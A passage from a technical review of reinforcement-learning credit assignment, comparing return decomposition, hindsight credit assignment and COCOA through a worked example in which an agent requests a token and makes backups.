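An agent trained on these proxy rewards would learn to make backups whether or not it had the token. At first it would also learn to request the token, but only because it makes more backups when it has the token. Once it made backups in both cases, requesting the token would add no reward until someone refitted the model on fresh episodes.

Conditioning on the full history removes the false credit, because the success rate is then 80% with the token and 20% without it, whether or not the agent makes a backup. This works for any habit when the model receives all the policy's inputs, because after a given history only the policy's random draw determines whether the agent makes the backup, and that draw is unrelated to anything hidden in the environment.

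Zhang states two conditions for determining credit from logged episodes. Exchangeability means that, given what the log records, the choice of action is unrelated to the outcome each action would have produced. Positivity means that both actions have some chance of occurring. Exchangeability holds when the log records the full history. Zhang proves that without exchangeability, even the sign of the credit can be undetermined. In the proof, a hidden coin fixes the action and the observed reward is always 1. These data are consistent with the action either raising or lowering the expected reward by one half.

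Near-perfect correlation strains the other condition, positivity. A regression on both the token and the backup gives them 0.6 and 0 on average, but the standard error of the backup's credit is

0.8 / √( n (1 − ρ²) )

where n is the number of episodes and ρ is the correlation between token and backup. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes that brings this error down to 0.06, a tenth of the token's effect.

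| Backup rate with / without token | Backup's credit if the model misses the token | Episodes per 1,000 with only one of the two | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 500 | 180 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.48 | 100 | 490 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.59 | 10 | 4,500 |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 0.60 | 1 | 44,500 |

Only episodes with one of the two and not the other help to separate them. If these make up 0.1% of episodes, a batch of 1,000 has none 37% of the time. The data then determine only that the two credits sum to about 0.6, so the backup could get all of it, none or half. Shapley values divide such credit by a fixed rule. Training tends to make the informative episodes rarer, because a policy usually becomes more predictable as it learns.

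### Smoothing the proxy rewards

Uniform redistribution avoids the ill-posed fit by not trying to separate the steps. In IRCR, which Gangwani and colleagues proposed in 2020, the proxy reward of a state-action pair is the average return of all episodes that contain it. If the state at the backup step records the token, the comparison between doing the backup and skipping it holds the token fixed, and the backup gets no credit. If the state doesn't record the token, the average return is 0.74 with the backup and 0.26 without it, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for the token. The backup then gets 80% as much credit as the token, and more episodes don't help because the averages are confounded.

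Ren and colleagues' own method, randomized return decomposition, lies between the two. It picks K of an episode's T steps at random, adds up their proxy rewards, multiplies by T/K and fits the result to the return. This is much cheaper than processing a long episode whole. Ren and colleagues prove that it also adds a penalty to the least-squares loss:

T² × (variance of the proxy rewards within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

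When K = T, the penalty vanishes, leaving plain least squares. When K = 1, the best solution is IRCR's average divided by T. For values of K between 1 and T, the penalty favours proxy rewards that vary little from step to step.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots. They hid the reward for each step and gave the agent only the total at the end of episodes of up to 1,000 steps. With K = 64 and 30 runs per task, randomized return decomposition generally learned faster and ended with better policies than RUDDER, IRCR and two other methods. It also beat a version without the penalty on most tasks. But these tasks suit the method, because the return is a sum of step rewards and most steps contribute something, which makes it reasonable to expect smooth rewards. In a command-line task with one decisive step among thirty, the same penalty would move credit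 from the token request to the idle steps around it.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (December 2023) keeps more of the history. It cuts each episode at a random point and trains a recurrent network so that its scores for the two pieces add up to the return. The reward for a step is the score of the episode so far minus its score one step earlier. A second network then averages these differences over the histories that lead to the same state and action. Taking the differences before averaging matters for the backup step. If the recurrent network has learned that the token affects the return, the difference at that step is zero for every history, so the average is zero even when the current state doesn't record the token.

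The paper also varied the number of cuts on four simulated robots, with five runs each. One or five cuts worked best. Neither making no cuts nor cutting at every step, which amounts to plain stepwise least squares, ever performed acceptably. This is some evidence that a return model needs to process stretches of an episode, though the paper measured only the agents' returns, not the credit given to irrelevant actions.

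### Learning a causal graph of the reward

Some methods, such as generative return decomposition (2023), try to learn which features of the state and action directly affect the reward. They represent these effects as a causal graph with an arrow from each such feature to the reward. A graph with an arrow from the token and none from the backup would assign credit correctly.

In the 90/10 case, ordinary episodes are enough to identify the token as the cause. The average squared error is 0.16 for a model that uses only the token and 0.192 for one that uses only the backup, and adding the backup to the token doesn't reduce the error. At 99/1, the two errors are 0.1600 and 0.1636. Choosing between the graphs then depends on the few episodes with only the token or only the backup, and a single such episode favours the backup one time in five because the token's effect is uncertain. A preference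 for graphs with few arrows will remove one of the two arrows, but it doesn't determine which. If the observations leave out the token, the backup is the best available predictor, so the learned graph draws the arrow from it.

A causal graph learned from an agent's ordinary episodes needs the same conditions as any other return model. It can organise the evidence better, for example by dropping features that clearly don't matter. But to separate the effect of a token from that of a backup that nearly always accompanies it, someone has to make the agent skip the backup more often.

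### Credit through memory

Another group of methods links a reward directly to an earlier moment that the agent remembers. In *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) designed tasks with three phases. In one task, the agent must first find a coloured square in a maze, then spends 30 seconds collecting apples for reward, and finally earns another reward by choosing the matching colour. Seeing the square gives the agent information it needs in the last phase. Hung and colleagues show that when the apple rewards vary a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient for the first phase is inversely proportional to their variance.

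Their method, Temporal Value Transport, uses an agent that stores a summary of every time step and can look up old ones. When the agent recalls a memory, the method passes the return it expects at that moment back to the remembered step, skipping the apples. This tends to filter out idle steps, which the agent has little reason to look up. However, the agent learns what to recall partly by predicting its future reward, and a backup that accompanies the token 90% of the time predicts that reward well. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) also point out that the method doesn't divide a reward among the past states that explain it, so a recalled backup could receive as much credit as the token.

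Raposo and colleagues do divide it. They train three small networks to predict each reward from the current state and all earlier ones, with the loss

( rₜ − g(sₜ) Σ c(sₖ) − b(sₜ) )²

where the sum runs over all steps k before t. Here b is the part that the current state explains, c(sₖ) is the contribution of an earlier state, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that determines whether earlier states matter at this moment. The contribution c(s) is the synthetic return. The agent receives it as an extra reward as soon as it enters state s, without having to wait for the real one.

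The main test was Key-to-Door, in which the agent has 15 steps to pick up a key for no reward, then 60 steps to collect apples for 1 point each, and then reaches a door that gives 5 points if it has the key. A standard agent learned to collect the apples but not to fetch the key reliably. With synthetic returns, it learned both in four runs. Raposo and colleagues also plotted the credit, which few of these papers do. It peaked when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero at the apples and the door. This is good evidence that the method can credit picking up a useful item despite unrelated rewards. A harder test would have added an action that has no effect but tends to occur along with picking up the key.

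Raposo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the paper's supplement. When several earlier states predict the same part of a reward, the regression doesn't determine which of them gets the credit. They suggest fitting the first state alone, then fitting the second to what remains, and so on, but they did not try it. In the 90/10 task this would give the token 0.6 and the backup 0, but only because the token comes first. On the Atari game Skiing, their agent reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the previous best, but this result needs some caution because the reported runs are the best four of 40.

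### Learning from successes alone

RUDDER needs many episodes to train its LSTM, including successful ones, which are rare in hard tasks. Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020), in *Align-RUDDER*, replace the LSTM with a technique that biologists use to compare proteins, and learn from a handful of demonstrations. The method works in five steps:

1. It groups changes of state into a small number of event types, which turns each demonstration into a sequence of events.
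2. It sets a score for matching events, higher for events that are rare in the demonstrations.
3. It lines up the demonstrations so that matching events fall into the same columns.
4. It summarises the columns in a profile of the shared strategy.
5. It aligns the agent's episode so far with the profile after each step, and the change in the alignment score becomes the reward.

In a small test world, the agent had to collect a key and then open a chest. Patil and colleagues trained an alignment model and an LSTM on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and measured how often each gave an important step more than the average redistributed reward. The rate was 0.96 for alignment and 0.46 for the LSTM. In the video game Minecraft, the full method mined a diamond, though not often.

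The detection rate measures whether important steps get credit, but not whether idle steps get it too. Align-RUDDER is weak on the second point because it looks for what successful demonstrations have in common, without failures to compare them with. In the 90/10 task, 80% of successful episodes contain the token and 74% contain a backup. If the demonstrator made a backup every time, the backup would appear in 100% of successes and look more essential than the token. Training a return model on failures as well would reveal that the backup is just as common in them. Align-RUDDER keeps RUDDER's final correction, but that helps only a learner that counts every reward.

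### Stepwise decomposition for language agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied these methods to language models. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's optimal redistribution to segments of a model's written reasoning. *SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of least-squares decomposition for agents that act in an environment. It first trains a 3-billion-parameter language model to imitate expert episodes, then has the model attempt each training task ten times. A second copy of the model, the progress estimator, learns to score every step so that the scores add up to the final reward. Its input is the whole history up to each step, so in principle its score for the backup can reflect that the agent already holds the token.

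Wang and colleagues then run PPO with the reward

1 × (progress score) + 0.5 × (1 if the environment can execute the action, otherwise 0)

in place of the final reward. They argue that the progress scores leave the policy gradient unchanged. This is true if the scores add up to the correct expected reward for every finished episode, but without a final correction, any error in the total remains. The argument also doesn't cover the second term. Every command that runs earns 0.5, half the value of completing the task, so an extra backup that runs without error is worth making even if its progress score is zero.

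The main results come from 134 unseen household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation whose training episodes average eight turns.

| Training method | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.9% | 95 |
| PPO | 73.9% | 99 |
| PPO with progress scores only | 77.6% | 104 |
| PPO with execution bonus only | 77.6% | 104 |
| PPO with both | 79.1% | 106 |

The progress scores helped by themselves, but so did a bonus for valid commands, which involves no credit assignment. Adding the progress scores to the bonus let the agent complete two more of the 134 tasks, too few to show a real difference. Wang and colleagues got clearer evidence by splitting the final reward evenly over the steps or giving random rewards. Both did about as well as plain PPO or worse, so the gain from the learned scores does not come merely from rewarding the agent more often. The paper compares success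 rates and does not examine how much credit idle steps received.

More recent methods keep the outcome reward and add step credit to it. *T2SPO* (2026) estimates an agent's progress by comparing its steps with past successful episodes, using an existing prediction model without further training. It reports higher success than GRPO on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Because it relies on past successes, it may treat a habit that recurs in them as progress, much as Align-RUDDER does. *AttnSR* (2026) adds positive or negative rewards to intermediate steps during PPO training. Keeping the outcome reward limits the damage from bad step rewards but doesn't remove it. Unless the added rewards cancel over the episode, as they do in potential-based shaping, a false bonus for making the backup still raises the total return.

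*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* scores each step without a return model. Its "progress advantage" is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability after reinforcement learning to its probability under the reference policy. The score takes little compute, but it reflects any mistakes made in training. In the earlier example of a faulty RUDDER forecast, training raised the probability of requesting the token from 50% to 98% and that of making the backup from 50% to 75%. Their progress advantages are therefore 0.67 and 0.41.

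## Hindsight Credit Assignment: asking which actions the outcome points back to

Return decomposition predicts an episode's outcome from its actions, while hindsight credit assignment (HCA) predicts the agent's earlier actions from the outcome. If the agent requests a token in half of all episodes but in 80% of the successful ones, the request gets credit for the success. If it makes backups as often in successful episodes as in episodes overall, knowing that an episode succeeded doesn't help predict the backup, so the backup gets no credit.

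Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed the idea as an answer to four problems with the usual estimates of an action's value:

1. Variance. Averaging whole returns takes many episodes.
2. Partial observability. A critic judges an action by the state that follows it. If the screen looks the same with and without the token, the critic gives both situations the same value, and the token request gets no credit.
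3. Time as a proxy. This is the reliance on recency described earlier.
4. No counterfactuals. Each episode improves the estimate only for the action that the agent took, even when the outcome also carries information about the alternatives.

### The hindsight ratio

Suppose the agent is in state s and reaches state y some k steps later. The state-conditional hindsight distribution h(a | s, y) is the probability that the agent took action a in s, given that it reached y. It depends on the policy π as well as on the environment. By Bayes' rule,

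h(a | s, y) = π(a | s) · P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

and dividing by π(a | s) gives the hindsight ratio:

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

The right-hand side is the probability that the agent reaches y if it takes action a, divided by the probability that it reaches y if it follows its usual policy. The agent can learn the left-hand side from past episodes by looking back from y. The ratio is 1 if the action makes no difference to reaching y, above 1 if it helps and below 1 if it hinders.

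With r(y) for the expected reward in state y, the action value is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₖ γᵏ Σ_y P(sₖ = y | s, a) r(y)

Replacing P(sₖ = y | s, a) with P(sₖ = y | s) times the hindsight ratio gives the paper's Theorem 1:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ · h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s) · rₖ ]

The average in this formula runs over all episodes that pass through s, whichever action the agent took there. An episode without the token therefore helps to estimate the value of requesting it, which deals with the lack of counterfactuals. The theorem requires only that the policy sometimes takes action a. Subtracting the value of the state gives the advantage:

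A(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄(s) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ · ( h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s) − 1 ) · rₖ ]

where r̄(s) is the policy's average immediate reward in s. If the ratio for a later reward is 1, that reward drops out of the sum and takes its noise with it. The delay k appears only in the discount γᵏ, so an early action can get as much credit as a late one. Harutyunyan and colleagues also prove a version in which h doesn't depend on k, so that a single model covers every delay.

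### The token and the backup

In the token-and-backup task, the hindsight ratio of the token request, given success, is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Half of all episodes succeed, so the request's action value is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and its advantage is 0.5 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.3, both correct. Going without the token has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and an advantage of −0.3. At the backup choice, the agent makes the copy in half of its successful episodes and half of its failed ones, so the ratio is 1 and the advantage is 0.

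The policy update becomes very simple. The policy gradient weights the change in each action's probability, ∇π, by the action's estimated value. Since ∇π equals π ∇log π, the π in the denominator of the ratio cancels. What remains, for the logit of action a and a single later reward r, is

update = r × ( h(a | s, y) − π(a | s) )

Each reward thus moves the policy towards the hindsight distribution. In the token task, a success changes the token logit by 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 and leaves the backup logit unchanged. On the four episodes where GRPO favoured the backup, HCA with exact probabilities raises the token logit by 0.3 in each of the two successes and never changes the backup logit. Even a lucky success without the token raises the token logit by 0.3, whereas REINFORCE would lower it by 0.5.

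The token choice now contributes 0.0225 to the variance of each episode's gradient, compared with 0.04 for REINFORCE with a baseline, and idle choices contribute nothing. With exact hindsight probabilities, the ratio of variance to squared gradient is 1 for any number of idle choices, whereas for REINFORCE it was about 85 with thirty idle choices.

The method also works when the agent's habit is to make backups in 90% of episodes with the token and 10% without. For an agent that holds the token, the backup rate is 90% in both successes and failures, so the ratio is still 1. If the hindsight model doesn't observe the token, it estimates the backup rate in successes as 74% whether or not the agent holds the token. The update then wrongly makes backups less likely for an agent with the token (0.74 − 0.9 = −0.16) and more likely for an agent without it (0.74 − 0.1 = +0.64). Successes with the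 token are four times as common, so these errors cancel on average. The habit becomes more random, but the agent doesn't come to favour backups overall. A return model that also didn't observe the token credited the backup with 0.48.

All these figures are for a final state that records only success or failure. If the state also shows the copied files, the hindsight model can infer the backup choice from it, and the ratio is no longer 1. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem.

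### How the state-conditional algorithm learns

In practice, the agent has to estimate the hindsight distribution. Harutyunyan and colleagues treat this as a classification problem. The classifier receives an earlier state and a later state from the same episode and predicts the action that the agent took in the earlier one. One round of training works as follows:

1. The agent plays up to T steps with its current policy.
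2. For every pair of an earlier and a later state, training adjusts the classifier to give a higher probability to the action that the agent actually took (cross-entropy loss).
3. Two other models learn to predict the return from each state and the immediate reward of each action.
4. For every state visited and every possible action, including those not taken, the algorithm adds up the predicted immediate reward and the later rewards, each multiplied by the action's hindsight ratio. If the episode was cut off after T steps, it adds the predicted value of the last state, weighted in the same way.
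5. The policy gradient then uses these estimates for all actions at once.

(Meulemans and colleagues report an error in the proof that justifies weighting the last state's value this way. They prove a corrected version, in which that value has its own hindsight probability, tied to exactly T steps later.)

Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that the classifier is easier to learn than a model of the environment because it predicts actions, which are usually far fewer than states. But the classifier lowers the variance only if it draws on more than the current batch of episodes. Suppose it only counted actions in the four episodes above. The agent made a backup in both successes, so the estimated probability of a backup given success would be 1, and each success would move the backup logit by 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, exactly as in REINFORCE. For any batch, if the hindsight probabilities are counted separately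 for each state and outcome, HCA and REINFORCE without a baseline give the same total update. Any reduction in variance therefore has to come from earlier batches or from a network that generalises across similar states.

### Conditioning on the return

The second estimator in the paper conditions on the return R of the whole episode instead of a later state. The return-conditional hindsight distribution h(a | s, R) is the probability that the agent took action a in s, given that it went on to earn R. A single number may be easier to learn from than a complicated state. The advantage is

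A(s, a) = E[ ( 1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, R) ) · R ]

where the average now runs only over episodes in which the agent took action a, and the ratio is upside down. For the token request followed by success, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.375. An agent with the token succeeds 80% of the time, so the average is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, the true advantage. For going without the token the factor is 1 − 0.5 / 0.2 = −1.5, which averages to 0.2 × (−1.5) = −0.3. The backup's factor is 0 in every episode.

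This estimator is REINFORCE with an unusual baseline, (π/h) · R, that depends on the action. A baseline normally must not do so. Here it is allowed because its average is the same whichever action the agent took. To prove this, Harutyunyan and colleagues use Bayes' rule to write π(a | s) / h(a | s, R) as P(R | s) / P(R | s, a). Averaging over the episodes with action a multiplies by P(R | s, a), which cancels and leaves

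Σ_R R · P(R | s) = V(s)

The algorithm therefore needs no separate value network. But it updates only the action that the agent took, and an improbable success gets a large weight. In the token task, the rare success without the token has a factor of −1.5. This raises the variance from the token choice to 0.048, slightly above that of REINFORCE with a baseline.

### Three small tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both estimators with a standard policy gradient that uses a critic. They designed three small tasks around the four problems, ran each method 100 times, and trained the hindsight classifier alongside the policy.

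In the Shortcut task, the agent starts at one end of a chain of states, and in each state it can either move one step towards the goal or jump straight to it. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives a reward of 1. On a chain of five states, state-conditional HCA learned to take the shortcut faster than the policy gradient. A second experiment estimated the shortcut's advantage from 1,000 episodes with a fixed policy. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, direct estimates became unreliable, while HCA's estimates stayed closer to the exact value. This is good evidence for counterfactual updates, since HCA could learn about the shortcut from episodes in which the agent didn't take it.

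Delayed Effect is closer to the token task. The first action determines the final reward, but the states in between look the same whichever action was taken, and they give random rewards. State-conditional HCA performed best with this noise. An intermediate state carries no information about the first action, so its ratio should be 1 and its reward should drop out of that action's credit. The return-conditional version did no better than the ordinary policy gradient, because its classifier has to predict the action from a return that includes all the noise.

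In a second experiment on this task, Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the noise but let each method use only three steps of reward plus a value estimate, so the estimate came from one of the look-alike states. The ordinary critic failed and state-conditional HCA succeeded, which they count in the main text as a success against partial observability. But they explain in the appendix that an exact hindsight distribution wouldn't have helped, because the look-alike state doesn't reveal the first action. HCA succeeded because the classifier changed faster than the policy and exaggerated the policy's current preference. When that preference was bad, the predicted value was negative, and the update pushed the policy away from it. The effect persisted across learning rates and starting points, but it comes from an error in the learned classifier, so it doesn't support the theory.

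In the Ambiguous Bandit task, the agent makes a single choice between two actions. Each action usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other one, and the two states give noisy rewards that average 1 and 2. Both versions of HCA beat the policy gradient when the agent could see which state it had reached. When it couldn't, the state-conditional version had nothing useful to condition on and lost its advantage, but the return-conditional version still improved on the policy gradient. The return-conditional version sorted returns into a few bins, and its results were sensitive to the number of bins.

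Neither version is better in general. The state-conditional one needs states that reveal the relevant outcome, and the return-conditional one needs a return that doesn't include too much unrelated reward. None of the three tasks checks whether a learned classifier gives zero credit to a habit like the backup.

### When the return-conditional estimator is biased

The proof that the return-conditional baseline averages to V(s) requires every action to have some chance of producing every return the policy can produce. Otherwise P(R | s, a) is zero for some returns, and these drop out of the average. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the condition fails in many relevant environments, and that the estimator is then biased even with exact hindsight probabilities.

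In a simple example of the problem, an agent succeeds at a job if it has an access token and fails if it doesn't. It requests the token half the time, so the value at the start is 0.5. The true advantages are therefore +0.5 for requesting the token and −0.5 for not requesting it.

| Choice | Return | Hindsight probability | Estimated advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request the token | 1 | 1 | (1 − 0.5/1) × 1 = +0.5 | +0.5 |
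| Go without | 0 | 1 | (1 − 0.5/1) × 0 = 0 | −0.5 |

An agent without the token cannot get a return of 1, so the baseline averages 0 instead of 0.5. The baseline therefore depends on the action. The average update to the token logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, half the true gradient of 0.25. If the agent requests the token with probability p, the estimated gradient is 1 − p times the true one. At p = 0.9 it is a tenth of the true gradient, so learning slows down as the agent improves.

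In this example the gradient still points the right way, but that is not guaranteed. Suppose that an agent without the token always earns partial credit of 0.5, and one with the token always earns 1. The estimated gradient is then

p(1 − p) × [ (1 − p) × 1 − p × 0.5 ]

which is zero at p = 2/3 and negative above it. The agent would settle on requesting the token two thirds of the time, although requesting it is always better. More data would not help.

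Meulemans and colleagues use a similar two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and −2, and the policy chooses the arms with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The true advantages are 1 and −2, but the estimator gives 1/3 and −4/3.

The two papers are consistent. Harutyunyan and colleagues state the condition in their theorem but leave it out of the later proposition that the baseline adds no bias, even though the proof of that proposition relies on the theorem. Their noisy tasks satisfy the condition because random noise lets either action produce any return. The original token task also satisfies it, because the agent can succeed or fail either way. But in many tasks the agent cannot succeed without acquiring something, such as the key to a locked door, and in those tasks the bias matters.

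The 2019 appendix already contains a remedy. It gives a formula for the action value that conditions on the return but averages over all episodes:

Q(s, a) = E[ R · h(a | s, R) / π(a | s) ]

This requires only that the policy sometimes takes action a. For the strictly necessary token, it correctly gives 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 for requesting the token and 0 for going without. Meulemans and colleagues tested an estimator of this kind on a simplified version of the Key-to-Door task. It was unbiased, but agents trained with it still learned poorly because the return mixes the door's reward with those of the apples. This problem does not arise when the only reward comes at the end, so the corrected formula is the better choice for such tasks.

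### Keeping up with the policy

The hindsight distribution changes whenever the policy does. Suppose the probability that the agent requests the token rises from 50% to 90%. The share of successes that contain the request then rises from 80% to 97%. If the classifier still estimates 80%, each success moves the token logit by 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so training discourages the useful action.

The master's thesis *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) found that the learned hindsight distribution lagged behind the policy on harder versions of Shortcut and Delayed Effect and on a simplified game of Pong. With exact hindsight probabilities, state-conditional HCA clearly beat the standard method on all the tasks. Training the classifier on extra episodes from a different policy could make it worse.

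*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) reports the same trouble with state-conditional HCA on Atari games, where a direct implementation barely learned. Its modified classifier starts from the current policy and learns only a correction. In the token task, the odds of a request given success are the policy's odds times 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. This factor stays the same however often the agent requests the token, so the classifier no longer has to relearn it as the policy changes. Before the classifier has learned anything, the factor is 1, so even a habitual action gets no credit until there is some evidence that it matters.

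Alipov and colleagues also replaced each reward with the critic's δ, which averages around zero, because negative rewards can increase drift in the policy. Suppose the classifier gives a backup a probability of 50%, but the policy has drifted to 60%. A reward of +1 gives an update of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which corrects the drift, while a reward of −1 gives +0.1, which increases it. Without this change, the policy collapsed into always choosing the same action on Pong, where returns can be negative.

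Centring the rewards, by subtracting a baseline from the return before applying the ratio, also reduces variance. Harutyunyan and colleagues write that state-conditional HCA does not benefit from a baseline, which is true of a baseline that the algorithm subtracts equally from every action's estimate. In the token task with exact probabilities, subtracting 0.5 from the return first gives the token logit exactly +0.15 in every episode, whether the agent succeeds or fails.

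With both changes, HCA outperformed a standard actor-critic method on many of the Atari games where credit assignment is difficult and the hindsight probabilities are learnable. But in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) still think inaccurate hindsight models may be the main obstacle to wider use. These models depend on the policy, so they usually train only on the latest episodes. Ramesh and colleagues also found that ordinary actor-critic methods are still preferable when useful feedback comes soon after an action. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the need for a separate classifier by having a language model rescore its own actions.

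### Hindsight-DICE and unstable ratios

The return-conditional estimator is more fragile than the state-conditional one because it divides by the learned probability h. If the classifier gives an action a probability of 1% when it should be 10%, the ratio π/h is ten times too large. In *Hindsight-DICE*, Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023) found that PPO with such ratios learned erratically and varied widely between runs. Clipping the ratios to between 0 and 1 made training steadier but slow.

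Their method estimates the ratio without dividing. It borrows a technique from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from another policy's data. If p and q are two probabilities, the expression

½ q φ² − p φ

is smallest at φ = p/q. A network can therefore learn the ratio by minimising the average of this expression over samples. Hindsight-DICE trains three networks: a hindsight classifier, a predictor of the return from each state, and the network φ, whose output it limits to between 0 and 1 by default.

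Velu and colleagues tested Hindsight-DICE on grid worlds, a lunar-landing game and simulated robots, with all rewards delayed to the end of the episode. It learned faster and reached higher returns than PPO and both simpler versions of HCA in most of these tasks, and did about as well as PPO on two of the robots. Its advantage over PPO grew with episode length. Each result is an average of only three runs.

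These results show that the method is stable, but they are weak evidence that it assigns credit accurately. In the derivation, the model learns the ratio π/h times a constant, the probability of each return under a uniform distribution. Velu and colleagues drop this constant and write that this only changes the size of the updates. But the credit is (1 − ratio) × return, so the constant also changes which value of π/h gets zero credit. In the token task there are two possible returns, so the constant is 0.5. The backup's ratio is then 0.5 instead of 1, and every success credits the backup with half the return. This noise averages out over many episodes, as it does in REINFORCE, but HCA was meant to remove it.

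The paper's ratios from a trained grid-world agent also support this. Velu and colleagues examined a position where moving left leads into a fire and moving right leads to a diamond, and considered a good and a bad final return for each move. The ratios ranged from 0.006 to 4.019 with direct division and from 0.014 to 0.139 with Hindsight-DICE. Hindsight-DICE therefore gives each move between 86% and 99% of the return as credit, and even moving towards the diamond gets most of the credit for a bad return. They acknowledge that with the default limit the method cannot discourage an action after a positive return. Raising the limit allows this but made little difference to performance.

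The classifier also looks inaccurate in this example. Moving right collects a diamond, and the policy does it 84.5% of the time, yet the classifier gives that move a probability of only 43.4% after a good return. Computing the ratio in a stable way can't correct such an error.

Velu and colleagues expect Hindsight-DICE to struggle when returns are only 0 or 1, as in many tasks for language agents, because the classifier needs varied returns to learn from. Two outcomes are enough in principle, since the token's ratio of 1.6 comes from success and failure alone. But the classifier needs examples of both, and an agent new to a hard task may have hardly any successes.

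## COCOA: measuring contribution to the reward, not to the state

The backup's hindsight ratio is 1 only if the final state leaves out the copied files, and a real final state would normally include them.

Every episode that ends in success with copied files on the disk contains a backup, so the backup's hindsight probability given that ending is 1. The policy makes backups half the time, so the hindsight ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the update to the backup logit is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, the same as in REINFORCE. After a success without copied files, the hindsight probability is 0 and the update is −0.5.

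Meulemans and colleagues call this a spurious contribution. The backup helped bring about that particular final state, but the agent could have earned the same reward in a state without the copies. Successes with and without copies are equally common, so the false credit averages to zero over many episodes. But each idle choice now adds 0.125 to the variance of an episode's gradient, as much as in REINFORCE without a baseline and twice as much as with one. With thirty idle choices and a final state that records all of them and the token, the ratio of variance to squared gradient is about 171, compared with 85 for REINFORCE with a baseline and 1 for hindsight credit that used only success or failure.

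Meulemans and colleagues propose Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), which measures an action's contribution to the reward instead of to the state.

### The contribution coefficient

COCOA starts from a rewarding outcome u, a description of a later state, action and reward. The designer chooses how detailed this description is. It can be just the value of the reward, a learned description of the object that produced the reward, or the whole state, which recovers state-conditional hindsight credit.

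The contribution coefficient compares how often the agent meets u after taking action a with how often it meets u under its usual policy:

w(s, a, u) = Σₖ P(uₜ₊ₖ = u | sₜ = s, aₜ = a) / Σₖ P(uₜ₊ₖ = u | sₜ = s) − 1

Both sums run over all later steps, so each is the expected number of times that u occurs. An action that doubles this number has a coefficient of +1, an action that makes no difference has 0, and an action that rules the outcome out has −1. Bayes' rule turns this forward form into a hindsight form, just as it did for the hindsight ratio:

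w(s, a, u) = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

The two forms agree in the token task. Requesting the token raises the chance of success from the usual 0.5 to 0.8, so the forward form gives 0.8 / 0.5 − 1 = 0.6. Looking back, 80% of successes contain a request, compared with 50% of all episodes, which also gives 0.6. The backup's coefficient depends on how much detail the outcome contains:

| Rewarding outcome | Requesting the token | Making the backup |
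|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.6 | 0 |
| Success with copied files on the disk | +0.6 | +1 |
| Success without copied files | +0.6 | −1 |

COCOA estimates the policy gradient from an episode as

Σₜ [ rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) Σₖ w(sₜ, a, uₜ₊ₖ) rₜ₊ₖ ]

The first term gives the chosen action credit for any reward that arrives at the same step, as REINFORCE does. The second term multiplies each later reward by the contribution coefficient of every possible action, including those the agent didn't take. For a success in the token task, it moves the token logit by +0.3 and leaves the backup logit unchanged. Meulemans and colleagues note that the coefficient replaces the discount factor, so an earlier action gets less credit only if it contributed less.

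The first term can matter when the environment gives the final reward at the same step as the last action, because that action then gets full REINFORCE credit, even if it was a useless backup. The calculations here assume the result arrives one step later. The original version of hindsight credit assignment avoids this misplaced credit by learning a model of immediate rewards, and the same model would work with COCOA.

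### What the outcome must record

An outcome with too little detail causes a different problem. Suppose u recorded only whether copied files were on the disk, not whether the agent succeeded. Copied files are equally common with and without the token, so the token's coefficient would be 0 and requesting it would get no credit, although its advantage is 0.3.

To rule this out, Meulemans and colleagues require the outcome to be fully predictive of the reward. This means that for someone who knows u, the earlier state and action say nothing more about the reward:

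P(rₖ = r | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, uₖ = u) = P(r | u)

The right-hand side must also be the same for every delay k. The reward meets this condition, as does any description that includes it. The gradient estimate is then unbiased if the coefficients are exact (Theorem 1 of the paper). The proof shows that the later rewards, weighted by an action's coefficients, add up on average to the part of that action's advantage that comes from later rewards.

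Success alone and success with a record of the copied files therefore give the same average update. The coefficients in the table also show why. Half of the successes come with copied files and half without, so the backup's coefficient for success is the average of the two detailed ones:

0.5 × (+1) + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

More generally, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the coefficient for a reward is the average of the coefficients for all the states in which the agent could have earned it, weighted by each state's probability given the reward. State-conditional credit uses only the coefficient for the state the agent reached.

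### When the state reveals every action

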